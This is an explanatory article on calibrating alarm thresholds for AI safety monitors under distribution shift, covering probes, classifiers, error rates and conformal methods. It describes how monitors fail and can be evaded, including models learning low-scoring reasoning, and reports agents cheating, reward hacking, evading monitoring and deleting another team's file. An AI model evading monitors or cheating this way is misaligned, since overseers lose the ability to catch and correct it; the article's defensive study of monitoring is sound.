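# Setting alarm thresholds for AI safety monitors when deployment differs from calibration

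## What an alarm threshold does and why it can fail in a new domain

A safety monitor checks what an AI model does while people are using it. It takes in a record of the model's work, which may be a user's request, the model's answer, the commands an agent has run, or the model's internal activity, and outputs a number called the suspicion score. A higher score means a more suspicious case. The operator sets a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds it. An alarm may block an action, send the transcript to a human reviewer, or start a check that needs more compute.

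Companies run monitors because training alone does not make models refuse harmful requests reliably enough. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this reason for Google DeepMind's monitors in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Some monitors are built to detect misuse by users, and others to detect misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception. In either case, the threshold is a number that someone chose using one dataset, and it still applies after the traffic has changed.

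### From a transcript to an alarm

Monitors differ mainly in what produces the score. The cheapest kind is the activation probe. While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), and these numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that developers train on the activations from examples labelled harmful or harmless. The simplest version multiplies each token's activations *x* by a learned list of weights *w* and averages the results over the *n* tokens of the transcript:

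score = (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n*

The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. But one harmful request inside a very long prompt hardly changes the probe's average, and Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe of this kind missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. The probe they selected for further work, which takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3%.

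Trained text classifiers, such as Llama Guard and Constitutional Classifiers, work on the words instead of the activations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes both as sorting requests and responses according to a safety policy. The probability such a classifier assigns to the label "harmful" can serve as the score.

An operator can also prompt a general-purpose language model to rate the transcript, without training it for the task. Alfano and colleagues did this with three models, asking each for a whole number from 0 to 100. Such coarse scores make it hard to set a threshold precisely, because many transcripts get the same score and lowering the threshold by one point can push the false alarm rate above the intended level.

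Some language-model monitors answer only yes or no, so the wording of their instructions, rather than a numerical threshold, sets how readily they raise an alarm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in live use that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. A fast first pass, instructed to err on the side of blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower pass, which can reason before answering, then rechecks whatever the first pass stopped. With both passes, the monitor blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, or about nine. A monitor with errors of this size can still be worth having. In a later experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while human testers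 caught 13.6% of the same commands.

### Error rates and ranking

The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm. The miss rate is the share of misbehaving cases that don't trigger one, and the detection rate is the share that do, so a monitor that misses 17% detects 83%. Raising the threshold can only lower the false-alarm rate and raise the miss rate, and lowering it does the reverse.

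Papers on monitors often lead with a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one misbehaving case and one harmless case at random. The AUROC is the probability that the misbehaving case has the higher score, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ P(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻)

Here *S*⁺ is the score of the misbehaving case and *S*⁻ that of the harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that this formula contains no threshold. Adding ten points to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but every case that had been less than ten points below the threshold now sets off the alarm.

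A monitor with a high AUROC can still be a weak alarm, even when deployment matches calibration. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in tool-using agents, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe detected 56.8% of the falsifying trajectories when the threshold was set for a 2% false alarm rate on neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set for 1%. The AUROC averages over all harmless cases, whereas a strict threshold depends on the few that score highest.

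### Why rare misbehaviour demands a strict threshold

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain misbehaviour, and the monitor catches 95% of those with a 1% false-alarm rate. It raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones (1% of the 999,900 harmless transcripts). A reviewer who opens an alarm at random has just under a 1% chance of finding misbehaviour.

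Catching all 100 would add only five true alarms, so better detection barely helps. To make half the alarms genuine, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of roughly one in 10,500. Almost all the workload therefore comes from the extreme upper tail of the harmless scores, and a small change in that tail can add thousands of alarms.

### Calibration, and the habit of calibrating on chat

Operators choose the threshold using calibration data, which are labelled cases that were not used to train the monitor. To aim for a 1% false-alarm rate, they score a set of harmless cases and set the threshold so that about 1% of the scores lie above it. Shire and Kim (2026) note in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that in their set-up, with 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold is close to the tenth-highest score.

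Using that threshold in deployment requires an assumption, usually that calibration and deployment cases are exchangeable. This means that their joint distribution is the same in any order, so nobody could tell from the scores which case arrived last. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, but exchangeable cases need not be independent. For example, cards dealt from a single shuffled deck are exchangeable, even though each card changes the odds for the next. Some guarantees need only exchangeability, but the high-confidence bound that Gao uses also needs independence.

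The current practice of setting a deception monitor's threshold at 1% false alarms on unrelated chat goes back to a probe that Apollo Research published in 2025. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from contrasting pairs of prompts and reported that it detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. In distinguishing deceptive responses from control responses, the probe had an AUROC above 0.998 on one model, but a threshold set at 1% false alarms on those controls missed 4% of the deceptive responses in one dataset.

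Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later replicated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that calibrates the threshold. Correcting the calibration lowered detection to 73.2%, more than twenty percentage points below the headline result.

Chat is convenient calibration data because it is plentiful and setting a false-alarm rate requires only harmless examples, not lies. But a 1% false-alarm rate set on chat applies to similar chat, and later tests on other material have gone badly. In one such test, reported in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a probe with an AUROC of 0.936 flagged none of 139 lies.

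### When chat gives way to coding

A domain is a kind of use, such as chat, coding or browsing, with its own distribution of monitor scores. In an invented example, an operator calibrates a monitor on traffic that is 90% chat and 10% coding. At the chosen threshold, the monitor flags 0.5% of harmless chat and 6% of harmless coding. The service then becomes popular with programmers.

| Domain | False-alarm rate | Share of calibration traffic | Share of deployment traffic |
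|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.5% | 90% | 30% |
| Coding | 6% | 10% | 70% |
| Overall false-alarm rate | | 1.05% | 4.35% |

The overall false-alarm rate is an average of the domain rates, weighted by how much harmless traffic each domain supplies. In calibration that gives 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.05%. In deployment it gives 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 6% = 4.35%. On a million harmless transcripts, false alarms go from 10,500 to 43,500. The monitor still gives the same transcript the same score and ranks cases within each domain as well as before. An operator who watches only the number of alarms could easily mistake the rise for an increase in misbehaviour.

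Coding made up only a tenth of the traffic at calibration but already caused more than half of the false alarms (0.6 of the 1.05 percentage points). A single overall false alarm rate doesn't show this.

Gaps of this size occur in real monitors. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, at one fixed threshold, flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.71% of harmless security questions, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. They accepted some of that gap on purpose, since they chose thresholds by weighting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. At that threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions and 5.73% of harmless security requests, although the comparison is rough because one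 figure counts whole sessions and the other single requests. Both probes had a lower false alarm rate on coding, while in the invented example coding has the higher rate. Which domain has more false alarms depends on what the monitor looks for, and the operator has to measure it.

A new domain can also lower a monitor's scores, causing it to miss cases it should flag. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a probe for prompt injection, instructions that an attacker plants in material an agent will read. Retraining on new data made the probe better than a standard one at ranking attacks above their harmless counterparts in unfamiliar applications (AUROC 0.85 against 0.78). But its scores there were lower overall, so at the default threshold it flagged 58% of plain-text attacks, while the standard probe flagged 95%. Such misses can go unnoticed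 for a long time because, unlike false alarms, they don't annoy people into complaining.

### Four kinds of shift

The move from chat to coding is a covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its score and label does not. Each domain keeps its own error rates, so an operator who knows those rates and the new mix of traffic can calculate the new overall rate, as in the table. This calculation is harder when deployment includes a domain that calibration didn't cover.

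Under a prevalence shift, misbehaviour becomes more or less common, but the distribution of scores within each class, harmless and misbehaving, stays the same. If the number of misbehaving transcripts in a million rises from 100 to 1,000, the false-alarm rate is still 1% and the detection rate still 95%. But there are now 950 true alarms and about 9,990 false ones, so the share of alarms that are genuine rises from just under 1% to nearly 9%. Real changes in traffic often combine prevalence shift with covariate shift, because a new domain may well have its own rate of misbehaviour.

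A score-mechanism shift changes the scores that the same inputs receive. It typically follows an update to the model under a probe, since the probe's weights were fitted to the old model's activations. Shire and Kim trained probes to flag harmful prompts, set each threshold for 1% false alarms, and then swapped the model while keeping the probe, threshold and prompts fixed. When the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911. A swap between two versions of the instruction-tuned model lowered the scores instead, and detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in AUROC. However, in 7 of their 18 comparisons the false-alarm rate stayed between half and double its old value. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning often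 put a frozen probe out of alignment, while quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, mostly left it intact.

Strategic shift is a change in behaviour made in response to the monitor or its threshold. A user whose request is blocked may reword it until it passes. A model penalised in training for setting off alarms may learn to write reasoning that scores low while otherwise behaving as before, and Alfano and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning can become a worse signal when training optimises against the monitor. Calibration data collected before the monitor existed contain none of these responses. Tests that replay old attacks have the same gap. When Alfano and colleagues ran their probe over successful attacks recorded by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacking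 software had received no feedback from the probe, so the 0.56% applies to attackers who have had no chance to learn what sets off the alarm.

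## Deciding what the threshold must guarantee

An operator who asks for "a 1% error rate" may mean that at most 1% of harmless actions set off an alarm, that at most 1% of harmless tasks do, or that at most 1% of all tasks contain misbehaviour that the monitor misses. Each of these may call for a different threshold. A more complete requirement would be "with 95% confidence, at most 1% of harmless coding tasks set off an alarm".

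The operator should settle the wording of the guarantee before looking at any calibration scores, because otherwise they may be tempted to pick whichever version the monitor passes. Gao applies the same rule to research on monitors, where nobody may strengthen a result by changing, after the experiment, what the monitor was supposed to detect.

### False alarms or misses

A limit on false alarms is easier to calibrate than a limit on missed misbehaviour because it needs only harmless examples. If misbehaviour is very rare, ordinary unlabelled traffic is nearly all harmless and can serve as calibration data.

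That shortcut fails when misbehaviour is more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Suppose an operator treats such traffic as harmless and sets the threshold so that 1% of sessions score above it. If the monitor ranks every evasive session above every harmless one, all the flagged sessions are evasive. The false-alarm rate is then zero instead of the intended 1%, and about half of the evasive sessions go undetected.

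Setting a limit on misses requires labelled examples of misbehaviour. If 2% of sessions contain misbehaviour, someone has to read about 5,000 sessions to collect 100 examples, and if only one in 10,000 does, they have to read about a million. Developers can stage examples instead, but staged misbehaviour may score differently from the real thing. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language-model monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its researchers estimated the monitor's miss rate on cheating they had found by hand, and they treat the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. Examples that people find are probably easier to spot than the rest, so a miss rate estimated this way is likely to be too low.

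The choice depends mostly on which error the operator can't tolerate. A team with ten reviewers needs a limit on false alarms, but if the monitor is there to prevent one irreversible action, the operator needs a limit on misses.

An operator who limits either false alarms or missed detections still needs to measure the other. For example, a threshold above every possible score produces no false alarms but detects nothing. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to cap false alarms on two collections of harmful and harmless exchanges, and the cap held on both. On one collection, a classifier trained for that kind of data detected nearly all the harmful exchanges, but on the other, Llama Guard's detection rate stayed below 80%.

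The gap was wider when they monitored a model solving mathematics problems. With false alarms capped at about 30%, a separate verifier model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions. Scoring solutions by the solving model's own token probabilities, which takes almost no extra computation, caught about half.

The usual compromise is to cap one error rate and then choose the threshold that makes the other as small as possible. An operator can also cap both, but if no threshold satisfies both caps, the operator needs a better monitor. Gao also describes assigning a value to each detection and a penalty to each false alarm, then picking the threshold that best balances the two, though this method limits neither error rate.

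### What counts as one case

An agent may take dozens of steps in a task, and a monitor that scores every step has dozens of chances to raise a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the monitor flags a harmless step, and let a harmless task have *n* steps. A single step passes without an alarm with probability 1 − *p*. If the steps are independent, all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

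P(at least one false alarm in the task) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If steps are independent, a 5% rate per step gives a rate per task of 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. To keep the rate per task at 1% over ten steps, the operator needs a rate per step of about 0.1%.

Steps in the same task are rarely independent, since they share a user, a goal and much of the same text. Without independence, the rate per task can lie anywhere between two bounds:

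*p* ≤ P(at least one false alarm in the task) ≤ min(1, *np*)

The lower bound holds because the task has an alarm whenever its first step does. The rate equals *p* if the same tasks set off the monitor at every step. The upper bound comes from adding the probabilities for the *n* steps, and the rate reaches *np* if no two alarms fall in the same task. For ten steps at 5% each, the rate per task is therefore between 5% and 50%. Gao points out that collecting more data on single steps can't narrow this range, because such data doesn't show how alarms cluster within tasks.

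A change in task length can make a threshold miss its target false-alarm rate per task, even if the scores for individual steps follow the same distribution as before. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 0.2% in a two-step chat and 4.9% in a fifty-step coding task.

The remedy is to score each task by its highest step score and to calibrate on those task scores. A task then has an alarm exactly when its score exceeds the threshold, and nobody has to model the dependence between steps. Schirmer and colleagues count alarms this way, once per sequence. The calibration tasks still have to resemble the deployment tasks, including in length.

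Sometimes the right unit is larger than one run. Gao grouped ten attempts at the same task into one case in a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. This suits a system that may retry a task up to ten times and is reviewed once however many attempts raise an alarm. It would not suit a system that runs each task once or makes no further attempts after the first alarm.

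The unit also determines what counts as a detection. If the unit is the task, an alarm anywhere in a misbehaving task counts as a success, even if it came from a harmless step or after the damage. Schirmer and colleagues therefore also measured how far a sequence had run before the alarm. Their single-threshold monitors flagged wrong mathematical solutions about halfway through. That may be early enough for a wrong proof, but a monitor meant to stop an agent from deleting a database has to be judged on single actions. AISI had its monitor label both whole trajectories and individual actions.

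### On average or with stated confidence

Calibration data are a sample, and a different sample would have given a different threshold. The true false-alarm rate of the chosen threshold therefore depends partly on chance, and there are two common ways to limit that rate.

A guarantee on average limits the mean of that rate over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Conformal risk control, a rule for picking a threshold from calibration data, gives this kind of guarantee. Suppose half of the possible calibration sets lead to a rate of 0.4% and the other half to 1.6%. The average is 1%, so a 1% guarantee on average holds, even though half of all operators would have a rate of 1.6%.

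A guarantee with 95% confidence is stronger. It requires that at least 95% of possible calibration sets produce a threshold whose true rate is within the limit. It also needs a stricter threshold and usually a larger calibration set. In the mathematics experiment, Schirmer and colleagues found that thresholds with an average guarantee caught more wrong solutions than thresholds with a high-confidence guarantee.

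An operator who calibrates once and keeps the threshold for a year depends on a single calibration sample, so they have good reason to accept the tradeoffs of a high-confidence guarantee. A guarantee that holds only on average is easier to defend for an operator who recalibrates every week on fresh data, because high and low weeks partly cancel out.

### Overall or in every domain

A limit on the overall false-alarm rate allows a high rate in one domain if the rates in other domains are low enough. In the earlier invented example, the low rate on chat kept the overall rate near 1% despite a 6% rate on coding, until programmers arrived and increased the share of coding traffic.

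If the operator had required at most 1% in each domain, that threshold would have failed immediately. A limit that holds in each domain also holds overall however the mix of those domains changes, because an average of rates that are all at most 1% can't exceed 1%. The operator can meet such a limit with one threshold strict enough for the worst domain, or with a separate threshold for each domain.

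The drawback is that every domain needs enough calibration cases of its own. Gao reported error rates for separate groups of AgentDojo tasks but gave no per-group guarantee, since several groups had too few cases.

Confidence that every guarantee holds also falls as the number of domains grows. With ten domains and a separate 95% guarantee for each, the chance that at least one guarantee fails can be as high as 40.1% (1 − 0.95^10) if the failures are independent, and 50% if they aren't. An operator who wants 95% confidence in all ten at once can ask for 99.5% in each.

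### Among all cases or among misbehaving ones

There are two ways to express a limit on misses as a percentage. The miss rate is a conditional error rate, because it counts only misbehaving cases. A joint error rate is the share of all cases that both misbehave and raise no alarm. If *π* is the prevalence, meaning the share of all cases that misbehave, and *m* is the miss rate, then

joint error rate = *π* × *m*

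A joint limit can therefore hold because the monitor is good or because misbehaviour is rare. If 100 transcripts in a million contain misbehaviour, a monitor that never raises an alarm has a joint error rate of 0.01%.

Prevalence can also change abruptly when the operator switches models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one agent, which had to free up space in a shared store, deleted a file that another team was still using. Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

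The table applies a hypothetical monitor to five of the models. In the third column, the monitor is assumed to miss 20% of each model's cheating runs. The last column gives the highest miss rate that would keep the joint error rate within 1%.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Joint error rate at a 20% miss rate | Highest miss rate for a 1% joint limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.16% | 100% |
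| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 0.82% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1.60% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 2.82% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 12.56% | 1.6% |

With GPT-6.2 Astra, the operator could switch the monitor off and still meet the 1% limit. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the monitor would have to catch more than 98% of the cheating to meet it. Even switching between two versions of Claude Opus changes whether this monitor passes. The rates are uncertain, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and an operator's own traffic will differ from the test scenarios. But the highest and lowest rates are so far apart that a joint limit calibrated with one model can't be applied to another without a new estimate of prevalence.

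Prevalence can change while the model stays the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed agents in networks of 256 and found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. At a 20% miss rate, the joint error rate would be 8.8% in the first group and 0.4% in the second. Catching cheats didn't reliably stop them from spreading. In another experiment from the paper, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

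A conditional limit doesn't depend on prevalence, but it does depend on what the misbehaviour looks like. A new model may cheat in ways that score lower than the old model's did, and the operator then has to measure the miss rate again.

Joint rates are still useful for planning, because multiplying the joint miss rate by the number of tasks gives the expected number of undetected incidents. But it is safer to set the limit on the conditional rate and, when a forecast is needed, multiply it by a current estimate of prevalence to get the joint rate. The distinction matters less for false alarms when misbehaviour is rare, because nearly all cases are harmless and the two rates are almost equal.

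### Why AUROC can't settle these choices

Which monitor is better can depend on the limit, so picking the one with the best AUROC before deciding on the limits can lead to the wrong choice. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models classify text better when they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. One task was to recognise unsafe prompts and responses, and the other was to recognise hallucinations, here meaning answers that the supplied reference text doesn't support.

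They ran eleven models with and without reasoning. Five were ordinary models, three were built for reasoning, and three were fine-tuned for one of the tasks. Each model had to choose between two labels, and its score was the probability it assigned to the label "unsafe" or "fail".

Reasoning usually raised accuracy but lowered detection at strict false-alarm rates. For a safety classifier based on Llama-3-8B, reasoning raised accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5 from 76.9% to 80.6%, but the reasoning version flagged 15.3% of safe texts at that threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, detection fell from 40.0% to 13.8% with reasoning.

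AUROC would have pointed to the right version of that classifier, since it was also higher without reasoning (0.884 against 0.855). For Qwen2.5-32B on hallucinations, it would have pointed to the wrong one for a strict limit:

| Qwen2.5-32B, hallucinations | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.8% | 81.7% |
| AUROC | 0.906 | 0.889 |
| Detection at 1% false alarms | 32.6% | 51.0% |
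| Detection at 3% false alarms | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Detection at 5% false alarms | 65.4% | 64.1% |

An operator who can tolerate a 5% false alarm rate would do slightly better with reasoning on, but one who can tolerate only 1% should leave it off.

Chegini and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning pushes scores towards 0 and 1, even for texts that the model gets wrong. In one case, a user asked for a script for a one-minute video about making money with AI tools. The model gave this harmless request a 9% probability of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% after. A strict threshold has to lie above such confident mistakes, and many unsafe texts then fall below it.

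The pattern has exceptions. On a set of questions about Covid-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B detected 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Averaging its scores with and without reasoning gave 58.0% detection over all the hallucination data, compared with 39.2% with reasoning alone and 51.8% without reasoning. Asking the same model to state its confidence as a number worked badly, with 10.0% detection on the safety data without reasoning, compared with 30.6% using label probabilities. All these figures use a threshold fitted separately to each dataset, so they leave out any performance lost by using one dataset's threshold on another.

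AUROC can also be measured on a different unit from the one the alarm budget applies to. In the AgentDojo test, Gao measured an AUROC of 0.922 for one probe over single attempts. But the alarm budget applied to cases of ten attempts each, and a threshold set for 5% false alarms at the case level detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions at least once.

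## Computing a threshold when calibration data match deployment

Once the operator has chosen a guarantee, they set the threshold by scoring the calibration cases, sorting them by score and working out how many harmless ones may lie above it. With 999 harmless cases and a 1% limit on false alarms, up to nine may lie above the threshold if the limit only has to hold on average, and up to four if it has to hold with 95% confidence.

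Both answers assume that deployment cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, although weighted versions of the rules can relax this assumption. In the formulas, *n* is the number of harmless calibration cases, *A* is the number of them that score above a candidate threshold, *α* is the limit on the false-alarm rate, and *δ* is the accepted chance that a guarantee fails (5% for 95% confidence).

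### A limit that holds on average

Conformal risk control picks a threshold in three steps:

1. Score *n* harmless cases that played no part in training the monitor.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the cases that score above it. This count is *A*.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which (*A* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

With 999 cases and a 1% limit, (*A* + 1) / 1,000 must be at most 0.01, so *A* can be at most 9. The threshold is then the tenth-highest score, because an alarm sounds only when a score exceeds the threshold.

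The added 1 stands for the next deployment case, which the rule counts in advance as a false alarm. This matters most in small samples. Suppose an operator has 100 harmless cases and, without the added 1, allows 1% of them, or one case, to raise an alarm. The threshold is then the second-highest score. A new case is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so it lands above the threshold with probability 2/101, or nearly 2%. With the added 1, the rule allows no calibration alarms and the probability is 1/101.

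*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves that the rule keeps the average error within the limit whenever the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. The proof starts with a hypothetical operator who can also see the new case's score and picks the lowest threshold at which at most a share *α* of all *n* + 1 cases raise an alarm. Each of these cases is equally likely to be the new one, so the new case raises an alarm with probability at most *α*. The real threshold is at least as high as this hypothetical one, because the rule counts the new case as an alarm whatever its score. Raising a threshold never creates an alarm, so the limit also holds at the real threshold.

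That last step requires a monotone error, one that never grows as the threshold becomes stricter. False alarms qualify because raising the threshold never adds any. Misses also qualify, but for them the stricter threshold is the lower one.

The rule also requires a minimum number of calibration cases. Even if none of them triggers an alarm, the left side of the inequality is 1/(*n* + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 cases. With fewer, the rule defaults to its safest setting, which for false alarms is a threshold so high that the monitor never raises an alarm.

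When the scores are distinct, the actual false alarm rate is close to the guaranteed limit. In the example, a new harmless case exceeds the tenth-highest of 999 scores with probability exactly 10/1,000, which equals the 1% limit.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, October 2026) shows that the rule can be stricter than the error limit *α* requires, and gives a method for using the slack. For each possible value of the new case, the method holds out each of the *n* + 1 cases in turn and adds up the resulting errors. If the total is less than (*n* + 1)*α*, the method shares out the difference and moves to a less conservative setting where the shares allow it. In an image-labelling test with 50 calibration images and a 15% limit, the average error rose from 14.21% to 14.95%, and the average prediction shrank from 10.77 candidate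 labels to 8.92.

This improvement doesn't help a plain alarm with distinct scores, because each error counts in full and the unused budget is always less than one error. It could help with graded errors, such as the fraction of a task's harmful actions that the monitor missed.

### From an average to a stated confidence

A rule can meet a limit on average and still exceed it on many individual data splits. In one test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the rule had to limit the average share of polyp pixels that an image model missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%.

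In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) found the same thing in a simulation with a 5% limit on false alarms. They generated 1,000 datasets and, for each, chose the lowest threshold that kept the false alarm rate on that dataset to 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had an actual false alarm rate under 5%, and choosing thresholds by five-fold cross-validation did no better.

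An upper confidence bound deals with this by leaving a margin for sampling error. For a fixed threshold, the bound is computed from the calibration data and falls below the true false-alarm rate with probability at most *δ*. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) uses such bounds to choose a threshold. The operator starts at the highest threshold, moves down for as long as the bound stays below *α*, and uses the lowest threshold reached.

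The operator can try many thresholds and still have at most a *δ* chance of choosing one that is too low, because the false-alarm rate never falls as the threshold is lowered. To end up too low, the operator must first pass the threshold at which the true false-alarm rate is exactly *α*. That happens only if the bound at that threshold is wrong, which has probability at most *δ*. The usual formulas for the bound require independent calibration cases from the deployment distribution, so this argument does too.

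The choice of bound makes a large difference. The simplest, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds the same margin at every threshold:

upper bound = *A*/*n* + √(ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*))

With 999 calibration cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the operator cannot certify a 1% limit even if no calibration case raises an alarm. Certifying any threshold at that limit would take at least 14,979 cases.

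An alarm either sounds or doesn't, so the number of calibration alarms follows a binomial distribution, and the operator can calculate the bound exactly. The bound is the alarm rate at which *n* cases would produce *A* or fewer alarms only 5% of the time. With 999 cases, four alarms give a bound of 0.91% and five give 1.05%, so the operator can allow four. Bates and colleagues recommend always using the exact calculation for yes-or-no errors. Their Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which also covers graded errors, would allow only three.

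Graded errors have no exact formula, so the choice of bound can determine whether the operator gets a threshold at all. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) looked for thresholds above which a language model's answers were reliable enough to release, in 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit. At strict limits, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of them, a bound that accounts for variance certified 72, and one based on sequential betting certified 80.

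### Reading the threshold off the sorted scores

For false alarms, the operator can skip the bounds and go straight to a rank in the sorted list. This is the order-statistic rule, which Tong and colleagues developed for Neyman–Pearson classification, where the aim is to cap one kind of error and then make the other as small as possible. (An order statistic is a value identified by its rank, such as the fifth-highest score.)

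Suppose the threshold is the *r*-th highest of *n* independent harmless scores. The true false-alarm rate then exceeds *α* with probability at most

P(fewer than *r* of the *n* cases fall in the top *α*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *α*ʲ (1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* = 0, …, *r* − 1

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *n*. The operator takes the largest *r* for which this sum is at most *δ*.

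This method works even though the operator doesn't know the cut-off that exactly 1% of all harmless cases exceed. A threshold set at the fifth-highest calibration score is too low only if that score is below the cut-off, which means at most four calibration cases are above it. Each case has a 1% chance of being above the cut-off, so the binomial formula gives the probability of four or fewer.

For 999 cases, the chances of zero, one, two, three and four cases above the cut-off are 0.004%, 0.044%, 0.222%, 0.745% and 1.873%. They add up to 2.9%, within the 5% allowance. Adding the 3.8% chance of exactly five would raise the total to 6.7%. So the threshold is the fifth-highest score, with four calibration alarms above it.

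| Calibration alarms out of 999 | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% | Average true rate | Rule that stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0% | 0.4% | Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, 95% confidence |
| 4 | 2.9% | 0.5% | Order-statistic rule or exact binomial bound, 95% confidence |
| 5 | 6.7% | 0.6% | |
| 9 | 45.9% | 1.0% | Conformal risk control |

The exact binomial bound and the order-statistic rule always agree on false alarms, since they are the same calculation done in a different order.

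The table also shows that conformal risk control is closely related to them. If scores have no ties, the true false-alarm rate at the *r*-th highest score follows a Beta distribution with parameters *r* and *n* − *r* + 1, and its mean is *r*/(*n* + 1). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains this result for the equivalent problem of prediction sets. With the tenth-highest score, the mean is 1%, but one calibration set in twenty gives a true rate above about 1.6%.

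An operator can therefore get high confidence by running the average rule with a smaller limit. Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) gives the binomial condition for choosing that limit. In the example, the limit is (4 + 1)/1,000 = 0.5%.

Halving the average false-alarm rate reduces detection somewhat, but the loss shrinks as the calibration sample grows. With 10,000 harmless cases, the rule allows 83 to trigger alarms during calibration, and the true rate of false alarms averages 0.84%.

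### Ties, repeated cases and wrong labels

Gao notes that the order-statistic guarantee still holds when many cases share a score, as long as the alarm sounds only for scores strictly above the threshold. If it also sounds for scores equal to the threshold, every harmless case tied at that value becomes a false alarm.

Ties make the threshold stricter than necessary. Suppose four of the 999 harmless cases score above 90 and thirty score exactly 90. The operator has to set the threshold at 90, because a threshold of 89 would produce 34 alarms. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar effect in a system that stops a model's mathematical reasoning once confidence is high enough. When one model stated its own confidence, the values were so coarse that the accuracy achieved moved in steps as the target changed. With confidence from a probe,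 accuracy changed more smoothly, which allowed finer control.

Repeated cases are a more serious problem, because the high-confidence rules need independent cases. If 999 transcripts come from 50 users, they may contain little more information about new users than 50 transcripts would. Drawing one transcript per user at random restores independence if the users are independent of each other, but it leaves only 50 transcripts.

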